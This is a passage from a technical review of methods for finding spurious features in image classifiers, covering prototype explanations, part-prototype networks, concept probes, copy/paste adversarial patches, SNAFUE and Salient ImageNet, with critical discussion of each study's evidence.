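### How well PCX prototypes describe the network

Dreyer and colleagues compared prototypes made from relevances with those made from activations. The table gives results for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, in that order, averaged over several layers. Higher values are better.

| Measure | Relevance (LRP) | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 12.2, 14.2, 7.4 | 11.9, 12.5, 6.3 |
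| Stability | 91.7, 90.6, 96.1 | 99.3, 99.2, 99.1 |
| Coverage | 56.4, 66.5, 71.3 | 27.5, 39.5, 36.1 |
| Outlier detection | 70.9, 78.8, 82.8 | 54.3, 57.7, 57.3 |

*Faithfulness* is the most important of these measures for finding spurious features because it involves an intervention. For each image, Dreyer and colleagues took the nearest prototype of the class, switched off its most relevant units one at a time, and measured the change in the logit. Relevance did better than activation in all three networks. The differences were small (0.3 to 1.7 points) but larger than the standard errors (about 0.1 or less).

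This test supports using relevance more than it supports dividing a class into strategies. If the separate strategies described the network better than one average, faithfulness should rise with the number of prototypes. It rose significantly only when Dreyer and colleagues switched off just the top 10% of units.

*Stability* measures how similar the prototypes are when PCX computes them from different parts of the data. Activations score higher than relevance here, but probably only because activation is spread much more evenly over the units, and two nearly uniform lists resemble each other whatever the network has learned.

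To measure *coverage*, Dreyer and colleagues mixed images from eight related classes, such as eight kinds of cat, and used one prototype for each class to sort new images. Sorting by relevances was much more accurate than sorting by activations, and well above the 12.5% expected by chance. But the differences between two species may be clearer than those between two strategies within one class.

*Outlier detection* used the same groups with five additional classes from the same family. A score of 70.9 means an image from the eight known classes has a 70.9% chance of receiving a higher likelihood than an image from the other five. Guessing would give 50%. PCX does much better when the outliers come from unrelated datasets. On networks trained to recognise bird species, it scored 98.0 on average, against 87.4 for Energy, an established method. Energy did slightly better on networks trained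 on ImageNet (99.6 against 99.1) and CIFAR-10 (89.5 against 87.2), but PCX has the advantage of also showing which concepts made an image look ordinary or unusual.

Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates of spread become unstable with few images. The layer they used most often in VGG-16 has 512 units, so fully describing the spread of one cloud takes 131,328 separate values. With eight prototypes in a class of 1,300 images, there are only about 160 images per cloud for estimating those values. The centres need far less data, so the prototypes are more reliable than the likelihoods, which also depend on the spread.

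### Networks that classify by comparing patches

PCX explains a network after training, while *part-prototype networks* build prototypes into the classifier. The best known is ProtoPNet. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works.

The first part of ProtoPNet is an ordinary convolutional network that turns an image into a grid of vectors, one for each position. The second part stores a set of reference vectors and compares each of them with every position in the grid. If d is the distance between a reference vector and the vector at one position, their similarity is

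s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 when d is 0 and only 0.7 when d is 1. ProtoPNet keeps the highest similarity for each reference vector, and a weighted sum of these values gives the logits.

During training, ProtoPNet replaces each reference vector with the nearest vector from a training image. This step, called projection, lets the network display every reference vector as a patch of a real photograph. An explanation then consists of pairs of patches, such as the wing in a new picture next to a wing from the training data. Among related networks, ProtoTree makes its comparisons in a decision tree, ProtoPShare and ProtoPool share patches between classes, and ProtoViT uses a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

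If a ProtoPNet for otters displayed a patch of water, this would be evidence of a shortcut, since the similarity to that patch is used to compute the logit. The evidence is less direct than it looks, however, for two reasons.

### Patches that mark the wrong region

To display a patch, ProtoPNet enlarges its grid of similarities to the size of the image and marks the area with the highest values. For a 7 by 7 grid and a 224 by 224 pixel image, each position corresponds to a 32 by 32 pixel square. But the vector at that position can depend on a much larger area, even the whole image. ProtoPNet may therefore mark a branch when the bird beside it produced the similarity.

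Xu-Darme and colleagues tested this by blacking out the pixels that a display method marked as most important, up to 2% of the image, and measuring what share of the similarity remained. For the prototypes of a ProtoTree trained on bird photographs, an average of 0.98 remained with the standard display, hardly better than the 0.99 with randomly chosen pixels. With a variant of LRP adapted to these networks, 0.78 remained. For a ProtoPNet based on ResNet-50, the shares were 0.39 with the standard display, 0.77 with random pixels and 0.31 with the LRP variant.

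They then used outlines of the birds to count the prototypes that appeared to show the background, meaning that the bird covered less than 5% of the displayed patch.

| Network | Standard display | LRP variant |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree (ResNet-50) | 35.4% | 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet (VGG-19) | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50) | 2.1% | 1.4% |

Most of ProtoTree's apparent background bias comes from the standard display, in which more than a third of its prototypes appear to rely on the background. The problem is much smaller for ProtoPNet, partly because Xu-Darme and colleagues trained it on photographs cropped to the bird.

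The low figures for the LRP variant do not show that the networks ignore the background. A patch that is 10% bird and 90% branch does not count as background under the 5% rule. The result also depends on how the pixels are chosen, and a third method put 8.7% of ProtoTree's prototypes on the background. Blacking out the pixels that the LRP variant marked left 78% of the similarity, so much of it must come from elsewhere in the image. A more direct test would cover the whole background and measure how far the similarity falls.

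### Birds classified by car patches

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, raise a more fundamental objection, which applies even if the display marks the right region. They trained ProtoViT to recognise 200 bird species, replaced each stored patch with the most similar patch, as measured inside the network, from a collection of car photographs, and trained the model further. They also tried replacements from photographs of bird species outside the dataset. The table gives the accuracy for three versions of ProtoViT.

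| Version | Original bird patches | Patches of other birds | Car patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

In the two more accurate versions, it made almost no difference whether the replacements came from birds or cars. In one prediction by the manipulated model, the strongest evidence for "least auklet", a small seabird, was the similarity between the bird's eye and a car's headlight.

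This is possible because a stored patch only serves as a reference point. A person can describe a location by its distances from almost any set of landmarks, as long as they are spread out. Similarly, a bird's similarities to many car patches can contain enough information to identify its species, and the last layer can learn to use them. The classifier's accuracy therefore does not show that its patches represent what they appear to. If a ProtoPNet displays a patch of water, the network may be responding to its colour or texture, or to something people would not notice.

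Someone has to manipulate the model to produce this result, as with the fooling circuits in generated prototypes. An inspector would notice an entire car, though perhaps not a small patch of black paint next to a black wing. The experiment therefore matters more as evidence about how to interpret patches than as a practical attack.

The replacement does not work on PIP-Net, a part-prototype network with no projection step, so Baniecki and Biecek attacked it differently. They fine-tuned it on medical images so that a small pattern in a corner would change the diagnosis, and they added a loss term that kept the explanation close to the original. In the most successful case, with images of skin lesions, the pattern changed 91.0% of the diagnoses, while accuracy on normal images fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. The displayed prototypes tend not to reveal this shortcut, but the researchers trained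 the network to hide it, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary shortcuts stay hidden.

### Concept detectors that respond to something else

Both PCX and part-prototype networks require a person to decide what a unit or patch represents. Researchers can instead start with a named concept and train a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the network's activations to predict whether the concept is present. The probe's weights define a direction in the network's activation space, which researchers then use to detect the concept.

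*Probing the Probes* shows that these detectors can have the same problem as the networks they are supposed to explain. For each of 148 concepts, such as "car" or "horse", the study trained a probe on activations from a ResNet-50, using 50 images with the concept and 50 without it. It then trained a second probe only on images without the concept, to separate those the first probe had wrongly accepted from others.

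On new images, the ordinary probes detected their concepts with an average accuracy of 81%. The probes trained on false alarms still reached 74%, compared to 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the directions of the two kinds of probe was 0.62, compared to 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". The ordinary probes had therefore learned much of what the false alarms had in common. Generated images for the "car" probe contained road and vegetation.

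The probes respond to more than such surroundings. Moving the activations in the direction of the "dog" probe raised the network's predictions for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with close to 50% for most unrelated classes. Training a probe to match the outline of the object also reduced its response to the background. But accuracy alone cannot show whether a probe detects the concept or its usual surroundings, for the same reason that test accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut in a classifier.

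A misaligned probe can be named for a core feature but partly detect a spurious one. For example, a probe for "otter" might respond partly to water. If a tester finds that the network relies on the "otter" direction, the network will seem to be using the animal itself, even if water accounts for much of the effect.

PCX avoids this problem because single units need no training on labelled examples. A person must still name each unit, usually from the images in which it is most relevant. A unit that looks like a cat detector in those images might respond to fur in general, which would change the interpretation of the "bucket" prototype. A useful precaution, which *Probing the Probes* cites from earlier work, is to look at images across the whole range of a detector's responses, not only the strongest.

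## Adversarial changes that people can recognise

An adversarial example shows that a particular change to an image alters the network's answer, without anyone having to name a unit or a patch first. But most attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method, change every pixel slightly, which looks like faint noise to a person. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* that people learn little from such an image except that the attack works. Noise that changes the answer from "otter" to "beaver" doesn't show whether the network had relied on the fur or the water. Some researchers therefore restrict the attack to changes that a person can recognise, such as an added object.

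### Useful patterns that look like noise

The noise may still reflect something the network has learned about the classes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks often alter patterns that do predict the class but that people cannot see.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if it agrees with the label on average:

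E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is *robust* if it remains useful when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every image:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is *non-robust*. Suppose each of 10,000 pixels is on average 0.006 brighter than normal in pictures of otters and 0.006 darker in pictures of beavers, while its brightness varies by about 1 from picture to picture. A single pixel barely helps to tell the two apart. Let f be the sum of all the deviations from normal, divided by 100. If the pixels vary independently, f averages +0.6 for otters and −0.6 for beavers with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign is right for about 73% of pictures. An attacker who darkens every pixel of the otter pictures by 0.02 lowers f by 2. Its sign is then right for only 8% of otters, although the change to each pixel is a fiftieth of the normal variation.

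Nothing in ordinary training stops a network from learning such a feature. Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment to show that real networks do learn features of this kind. They took photographs from a training set and chose a new class for each. They altered each photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to the new class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of cats labelled "dog". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

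| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row gives the strongest evidence, because a network could score well there only by learning from the small alterations. The fixed rule might label all cats "dog", for example, so a network that learned from their visible features would misclassify cats as dogs in the test.

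Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objects that the alterations can also carry traces of robust features, and attributes at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy to these traces when the new class is random. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain how this can happen. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels make the feature unrelated to the label, but an attack that moves it by 0.1 towards the new class creates a weak correlation that a network can learn. With the fixed rule, the feature still strongly indicates the wrong class, so leakage cannot explain the result in the last row.

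In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one classifier rather than any feature of the data. Engstrom and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that useful non-robust features cause part of the problem. The title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) indicates that the debate continues.

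The reply also distinguishes *sensitivity* from reliance. A network may give a large weight to a feature that doesn't help it classify new photographs, and an attacker can then change the network's answer by changing that feature. We therefore can't tell from a changed answer alone whether the network relies on the feature or is only sensitive to it, even when people can recognise the change.

### Does an invisible pattern count as spurious?

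A pattern that nobody can see is spurious if we judge it by the meaning of the label. The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* disagrees, arguing that such a pattern is legitimate for a classifier to use because no rule gives priority to the features that people notice. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues that these patterns can't be dismissed as overfitting, since they help to classify new photographs. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed the computer's label for adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them, so the line between visible and invisible patterns is not sharp.

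These positions are compatible, since spurious features can be useful, as water is for recognising otters. In practice, it matters more where the pattern comes from, which might be the fine structure of otter fur or the way websites that host otter photographs compress their images. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on photographs from the same collections as the training pictures, so their results cannot distinguish between these two origins. A test on photographs from another source would distinguish between them, since a pattern due to compression should no longer help the network recognise otters.

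Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. For example, the penalties that make generated prototypes recognisable also hide some of the features the network uses. But an explanation can still correctly describe part of the network's behaviour. A network that uses invisible patterns may also rely on water, and an attack with recognisable objects can reveal that reliance.

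### A baseball on a whale

The earliest ImageNet example that Casper and colleagues cite comes from *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), which introduced a map of the patterns that a layer of InceptionV1 responds to. The method records the layer's activations at one random position in each of a million ImageNet photographs and places similar ones close together. It then averages neighbouring activations and uses feature visualisation to generate an image for each average.

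In a post of the same title, Carter (2019) describes a map for the class "great white shark" that shows water and triangular fins, as expected, but also something like a baseball. Carter suggests that the network confuses the red stitching of a baseball with a shark's open mouth. Pasting part of a baseball photograph into a picture of a grey whale changed the network's classification from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

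This is a *copy/paste attack*, in which someone pastes one natural image into another so that the classifier gives an unrelated answer. The generated image suggests a hypothesis, which can be tested by pasting in a real baseball. The map can only show patterns that occur in the photographs used to make it, and it doesn't show which pictures to paste the baseball into.

### Attacks drawn by an image generator

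Casper and colleagues make the choice of pictures part of the search. They use BigGAN, a network that generates realistic images from lists of numbers. They change the activations inside the generator instead of the pixels of the image, so the attack tends to produce shapes and textures that people can describe. In the most successful version, the generator draws a square patch that covers a sixteenth of a photograph. The search looks for the change δ inside the generator that minimises

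E[ℓ(A(x, δ, t, l), target)] + R

Here x is a photograph of the source class, such as "bee", t is a random transformation such as blurring or rotation, and l is a random position. A is the photograph with the patch pasted in, ℓ is the loss for the target class, such as "fly", and R penalises rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. The same δ has to work for many photographs and positions, so it cannot depend on the peculiarities of any one of them.

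The resulting patches do not depend on exact pixel values. Casper and colleagues printed the ten most effective of 100 patches and photographed each next to nine objects, such as a banana and a toaster. The network's average confidence in the target class was 0.31, though it varied widely.

The patches that turn bees into flies contain coloured circles, so Casper and colleagues hypothesised that the network classifies a bee together with colourful balls as a fly. But the patches might instead work because of some faint pattern within the circles, a possibility they call "hidden motifs". To test the hypothesis, they used a natural object with coloured circles, a traffic light. In their main example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph as "bee" with 55% confidence, but as "fly" with 97% confidence once a traffic light was pasted in.

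The size of this effect depends on the initial probability of "fly", which was one of the classes sharing the remaining 45%. The traffic light multiplied the odds of "fly" by about 48 if that probability was 40%, and by about 3,200 if it was 1%. The example is also a favourable one, because for each pair of classes Casper and colleagues display the six photographs out of fifty on which pasting most raised the target's confidence. They do not report how often a traffic light changes the classification of an ordinary photograph of a bee.

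The example shows why an attack can find features that a prototype misses. Casper and colleagues generated images that maximise the "fly" logit and found little in them that resembled a traffic light. In another pair of classes, a blue object turned Indian elephants into African elephants, although generated images of African elephants were no bluer than those of Indian elephants. The classifier's answer changes from "bee" to "fly" when the "fly" logit overtakes the "bee" logit. Suppose wings raise both logits by 5, while coloured circles raise "fly" by 1 and lower "bee" by 3. A prototype of "fly" would show wings, because they raise its logit most. Adding wings to a photograph of a bee would leave the difference between the logits unchanged, but adding circles would shift it by 4 towards "fly".

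### SNAFUE

Until 2022, a person had to look at the synthetic patches, think of a similar object and test it. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated these steps with SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). For a given source and target class, SNAFUE works as follows.

1. Generate 30 synthetic patches that turn the source class into the target class, and keep the ten most effective.
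2. Run these patches and 265,457 natural images through the network, and record each one's activations in the layer before the output. This list of activations is the image's embedding.
3. Select the 300 natural images whose embeddings are most similar to that of any synthetic patch, leaving out images for which the target class is among the network's ten most likely answers.
4. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class, and keep the ten that raise the network's confidence in the target class most.

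Pasting every natural image into all 50 photographs would require over 13 million pictures for each pair of classes. Comparing embeddings reduces this to 15,000, and the network needs to process the natural images only once for all pairs. The method assumes that images with similar embeddings have similar effects when pasted, and the last step checks this.

Casper and colleagues applied SNAFUE to a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The method reproduced all nine copy/paste attacks on ImageNet they knew of, usually with features similar to the originals. They then paired each of the 1,000 classes with the five classes the network most often confused it with, and collected ten natural patches for each pair. They define a patch's success rate as the share of photographs the network assigns to the target class with the patch, minus the share without it. Of the 50,000 patches, 3,451 (6.9%) had a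 success rate of at least 50%.

Casper and colleagues found that pictures of cats changed the predicted class from "envelope" to "carton", and pictures of young children changed it from "bicycle-built-for-two" to "tricycle". They attribute both results to biases in the dataset. The cat result agrees with a finding by Dreyer and colleagues, who used a different method and a different network and found photographs of cats in boxes in the "carton" class. Other results from Casper and colleagues seem to reflect confusion between things that look alike. Black and white birds changed the prediction to "killer whale", and red or orange cars changed it to "fiddler crab".

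For comparison, Casper and colleagues cut patches from the middle of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same proportion. Of these, 10.4% reached a success rate of 50%. Patches from the target class therefore succeed only somewhat more often than the unrelated objects that SNAFUE finds, which makes the 6.9% fairly impressive. But Casper and colleagues did not test randomly chosen natural images, so it is unclear how much of the 6.9% depends on what the patch shows. In all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one patch changed the answer on at least one photograph, but this is easy to achieve with 500 combinations of patch and photograph per pair.

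Attacks between dissimilar classes were much harder. Casper and colleagues tried to make the classifier mistake ten classes of clothing for ten classes related to traffic, such as "jersey" for "fire engine". They chose these classes because clothing usually appears with people, and a car that overlooks pedestrians is dangerous. Only one of the 1,000 natural patches succeeded on at least half of the photographs, although 54% succeeded on at least one. The synthetic patches usually succeeded on more than half. Casper and colleagues see the natural patches' poor results as a limitation either of SNAFUE or of copy/paste attacks between unrelated classes.

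In the earlier study, Casper and colleagues used shrunken photographs of randomly chosen target classes as patches. The classifier's average confidence in the target class was only 0.0024. Synthetic patches of the same size often change the classifier's answer, so they must contain something stronger than a recognisable object. This may be an exaggerated version of a visible feature or a pattern that people overlook. A hypothesis based on a synthetic patch is therefore unreliable until a test with a natural object confirms it.

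### From a changed answer to reliance

Suppose pasting a cat into an image changes a network's prediction from "envelope" to "carton". This could happen for several reasons other than the network relying on cats to recognise cartons in ordinary photographs.

The cat may just hide the envelope. SNAFUE's patches measure 100 by 100 pixels, cover 15% of a 256 by 256 picture, and can land anywhere. If the logits are 10 for "envelope" and 9 for "carton", a patch that lowers them by 2 and 0.5 changes the answer to "carton" without adding any evidence for it. This is most likely for the similar classes, because the network already tends to confuse the target with the source. A tester can check by pasting a plain rectangle or a random photograph in the same place, and recording whether the logit for "carton" rises. The probability of "carton" is less informative, because it also rises when the logit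 for "envelope" falls.

Even if the logit rises, the cause may be something other than the cat. SNAFUE found patches that change the label from "redbone" to "vizsla", both breeds of dog. Several of them showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and Casper and colleagues could not tell which of these mattered. The cause may also be invisible, since the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues implies that ordinary photographs contain predictive patterns that people cannot see. Ten successful pictures of cats suggest that the cat matters, but SNAFUE selected them because they succeeded. A better test would be to paste in many random pictures of cats, and as many of dogs, and compare the results.

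Selection also inflates the success rates, because Casper and colleagues appear to have chosen and scored the patches on the same 50 photographs. If each of the 300 candidates had a true success rate of 20%, the ten that did best on a random 50 photographs would succeed on about a third of them by chance. Testing the chosen patches on new photographs would give an unbiased rate.

A pasted picture is also unlike anything in the training data. It has sharp edges, and the cat may be larger than the envelope or float above it. Geirhos and colleagues built networks that deliberately treat ordinary and artificial images differently, and an ordinary network may also respond to a pasted cat in a way that it never responds to a real one. A pasting experiment therefore shows that the network is sensitive to the cat in pasted pictures, but not that it relies on cats in ordinary ones. To check for reliance,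 a tester could take real photographs of cats in cartons, remove the cat with an image editor, and measure how far the "carton" logit falls.

That test can't be applied to the baseball, because photographs of sharks rarely include one. For the same reason, the baseball is not a spurious feature of "great white shark" in the sense of something that often appears with the class in the data. If Carter's explanation is right, the network relies on the shark's mouth, a core feature, but detects it so crudely that it also responds to stitching. The remedy would also differ. Adding photographs of cartons without cats might weaken the association with cats, but the "great white shark" photographs presumably have no baseballs to remove. Teaching the network to distinguish stitching from a shark's mouth would require pictures of stitching with other labels, and ImageNet already has a class for baseballs.

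SNAFUE can also miss the most serious cases. Its third step discards any natural image for which the target class is among the network's ten most likely answers. This is meant to remove pictures that show the target class, although some still get through, such as the pictures of African elephants that turned "hippopotamus" into "Indian elephant". But the rule also removes a photograph of a bird feeder that the network classifies as "hummingbird", which is what Neuhaus and colleagues call a harmful spurious feature. SNAFUE is therefore better at finding features that change the answer in combination with another object than features that trigger a class by themselves.

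## Searching all of ImageNet with adversarially trained networks

SNAFUE works on one pair of classes at a time and tends to miss features that trigger a class by themselves. Other methods can find such features and cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They use an *adversarially trained network*, which is trained on adversarial examples so that small changes to an image no longer alter its prediction. Pictures generated from the network's units usually show something recognisable, so people can sort thousands of units into core and spurious features.

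### Why the units are easier to see

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training photographs. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst image near each photograph:

min_θ E[max_x′ ℓ(h(x′), y)], where ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ρ

For each photograph x with label y, an attack looks for the image x′ with the highest loss within a distance ρ of x. Training then adjusts the weights θ so that the network h classifies x′ correctly. Singla and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained this way with a Euclidean distance of ρ = 3. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour image, would move each value by about two of the 256 brightness levels, but an attack can also concentrate the change in one place.

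Non-robust features are of little use to an adversarially trained network, because the attack can reverse them in every training picture. The network has to use patterns that take a larger change to create or erase, such as a buckle or a stretch of water. Gradient ascent therefore has to draw something like a buckle to activate one of the network's units strongly. In an ordinary network, noise is enough, so feature visualisation normally needs penalties and random transformations. Singla and colleagues credit Engstrom and colleagues with showing that adversarially trained networks give recognisable pictures without these aids.

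This makes it possible to combine prototypes with adversarial changes. A person sees a unit's prototypes, which are the photographs that activate it most, along with heatmaps of the responsible regions. The person then sees the same photographs after a *feature attack*, which works like an ordinary adversarial attack but increases the unit's activation instead of the loss, and studies what changed. In an example from Singla and Feizi, the heatmap covers both a cougar and some wires. The feature attack amplifies the wires, so the unit probably responds to those.

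Singla and colleagues asked crowd workers to describe 1,200 of these visualisations. For more than 800 of them, the average ratings for ease and confidence were both above 3 on a Likert scale. Workers said the heatmap was the most helpful view in 43% of answers, the feature attack in 18% and both in 32%. The ratings show that people could describe the visualisations, but not that their descriptions were correct.

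### Explaining a network's errors

Singla and colleagues built a method called *Barlow* on these units to look for features associated with a network's errors. It can examine an ordinary network, using the adversarially trained one only to describe the photographs. For each class, Barlow records which training photographs the ordinary network misclassifies. It then selects the 20 units whose activations give the most information about these errors, and trains a small decision tree to divide the photographs into groups with high and low error rates.

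For purses, the tree splits the photographs by the activation of a unit that responds to buckles. The ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies 30.85% of all purses and 41.79% of those with a weak activation, a group that contains 64.09% of the errors. This group therefore makes up about 47% of the purses, and the error rate for the rest is about 21%. Purses without a clear buckle thus have an error rate about 21 percentage points higher than those with one, almost twice the reported increase of 10.94 points over the class average.

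Fourteen machine learning practitioners at Microsoft tried the method on an adversarially trained network. Each examined two groups of photographs, and ten could describe the features in both. One noticed that a feature used for seat belts looked like a hair detector. To fix the errors, they most often proposed collecting more data.

Barlow does not test whether the missing feature causes the errors. Purses without buckles may also have unusual shapes, for example, and the shapes could be the cause. Singla and colleagues leave causal tests to future work. Singla and Feizi also point out that Barlow will miss a spurious feature if the network classifies nearly every photograph correctly because of it, since there are then few errors to explain. One example is the network that recognised 95.4% of drakes but relied on the water.

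### Labelling units and adding noise

Singla and Feizi therefore select units by their contribution to the class logit instead of their association with errors. The importance of unit j for class k is

wₖⱼ × (average of φⱼ over the training images that the network assigns to k)

For each of 232 classes, five crowd workers judged whether each of the five most important units responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. A unit counted as spurious for a class if a majority chose one of the last two. Of the 1,160 pairs of class and unit, 160 were spurious, in 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were spurious.

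The workers saw only five photographs per unit. To extend their judgements to more photographs, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training photographs of the class that activated each unit most, about 5% of the class. In a second study, workers compared the five of these 65 with the highest activations and the five with the lowest. For 152 of the 160 spurious units, most workers agreed that the heatmaps marked the same thing in both sets. The result is *Salient ImageNet*, a collection of 52,521 images with masks for core and spurious regions.

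The masks make it possible to test a different network for reliance. If m is the mask and z is random noise, the altered image is

x + σ(z ⊙ m)

where ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel and σ sets the strength of the noise. With σ = 0.25, a person can still recognise everything in the image. The table gives the fall in an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy when noise covers the spurious feature.

| Class | Spurious feature | Fall in accuracy | Net loss out of 65 images |
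|---|---|---|---|
| Space bar | Keys | 46.15 points | 30 |
| Band aid | Fingers | 41.54 points | 27 |
| Plate | Food | 32.31 points | 21 |
| Butterfly | Flowers | 21.54 points | 14 |
| Potter's wheel | Vase | 21.54 points | 14 |

These effects are large, but they apply to the photographs in which the unit is most active. Noise over the fingers would probably matter less in an average photograph of a band aid, where fingers may be small or absent. The masks are also imprecise because they come from a coarse grid of activations enlarged to the size of the image, so noise meant for the fingers can spill onto the band aid.

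In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. This criterion is lenient because it can compare the spurious feature where noise does the most damage with the core feature where it does the least. Noise on a single core feature may do little damage because if it covers a duck's head, for example, the network can still use the wings. Averaged over the classes, noise on core and spurious regions did similar damage to all four ordinary networks tested. Singla and Feizi conclude that these networks do not distinguish between the two kinds of feature, but imprecise masks could also make the effects look more alike than they are.

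The differences between classes are clearer. A network recognised every ostrich and triumphal arch image in the test. With very strong noise (σ = 2) on the spurious regions, accuracy fell to about 40% for the arches and almost to zero for the ostriches.

Singla and Feizi warn that the method may miss signals with no definite location in the image, such as race or gender. It could therefore miss a classifier's reliance on skin colour for the class "basketball".

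### Ranking photographs by their spurious features

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri and colleagues extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes. Of 5,000 pairs of class and unit, 630 were spurious, spread over 357 classes. They then used the spurious units to sort the photographs in each class. An image's *spuriosity* is

(1/|S|) Σᵢ∈S (φᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where S is the set of spurious units for the class, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of unit i over the class. If a water unit has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for otters, an otter image with an activation of 3 scores 2 on that unit, and one with an activation of 1 scores −2. The top of the ranking shows otters in water, and the bottom shows otters on land.

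The *spurious gap* is the difference in accuracy between the ten validation images ranked highest and the ten ranked lowest. All 89 networks tested were less accurate on the lowest ten, by 10 to 30 percentage points on average over the classes. This test requires no image editing, so it avoids the problems of noise and masks. But the two groups may differ in other ways, such as the size of the otter in the picture.

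The gaps for individual classes were similar across networks, with an average correlation of 0.69. Their variance was 3.1 times larger across classes than across networks. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that the training data affect this kind of bias far more than the training method does. Both figures may overstate the influence of the training data, because every network was tested on the same twenty images per class. If the true accuracy were 80% in both groups of ten, the gap for one class would have a standard error of about 18 points. A class whose bottom ten images happened to be difficult would show a large gap in all the networks, even if none relied on a spurious feature. Testing each network on different images would remove this shared error.

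In 15.7% of the 357 classes, the average gap was negative, so networks did better without the spurious feature. The most extreme case is "car wheel", where accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the images at the top. The spurious feature is the body of the car, which is a core feature of the classes for types of car. Many of these photographs show a whole car more prominently than its wheel, so part of the problem is that ImageNet gives each picture only one label.

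Moayeri and colleagues also used the ranking to correct five networks. They retrained only the last layer of each network on the 100 training images with the lowest spuriosity in each of the 357 classes. This reduced the gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. Retraining on random images from the same classes did not close the gap. The earlier layers must therefore already contain enough information to recognise many of the objects without their usual surroundings.

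Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and data, so the researchers in the same study avoided repeating it for every dataset. They kept the units of a network adversarially trained on ImageNet and fitted only a new last layer. For hair colour in celebrity photographs, they found units that responded to faces, and the people in the images that most activated these units appeared to share the same race. A network might therefore associate brown skin with brown hair. The method can sometimes pick up signals related to race, but someone has to notice the pattern in the photographs.

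### Finding features that trigger a class alone

Neuhaus and colleagues looked specifically for harmful spurious features. They also replaced single units with combinations of units, because one unit often responds to several things and the five most important units may respond to nearly the same kind of photograph. Their method, neural PCA, has five steps.

1. For every training image of class k, list the contributions ψⱼ(x) = wₖⱼ φⱼ(x) of all units to the class logit, and subtract the class average ψ̄.
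2. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions v₁, v₂ and so on along which these lists vary most. The directions are at right angles to one another.
3. Calculate how much each component adds to the logit: αₗ(x) = ⟨1, vₗ⟩⟨ψ(x) − ψ̄, vₗ⟩. Here ⟨1, vₗ⟩ is the sum of the entries of vₗ.
4. For each of the 128 components with the most variance, start from a plain grey image and change it, within a limit, to raise αₗ. Keep the ten components whose generated images the network assigns to class k with the highest confidence.
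5. Show a person each of these images together with the five training photographs that have the highest αₗ, and heatmaps of all six.

Suppose a class has two units and a component v = (0.6, 0.8). If a photograph's contributions exceed the average by 3 and 4, its projection onto v is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The entries of v add up to 1.4, so α is 5 × 1.4 = 7. This equals the total excess, 3 + 4, because the deviation lies entirely along v.

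The fourth step gives the first sign that a feature may be harmful. If the generated image for "hummingbird" shows a feeder and no bird, and the network confidently classifies it as "hummingbird", the feeder may be enough to produce that prediction. A person marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something outside the class, the photographs consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the class object.

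The table compares the scale of the three searches.

| Search | Candidates | Judged spurious | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salient ImageNet | 1,160 in 232 classes | 160 in 93 classes | Five crowd workers per candidate |
| Spuriosity rankings | 5,000 in 1,000 classes | 630 in 357 classes | Crowd workers |
| Neural PCA | 10,000 in 1,000 classes | 322 in 230 classes | One researcher for about 13 hours, then a second person's check |

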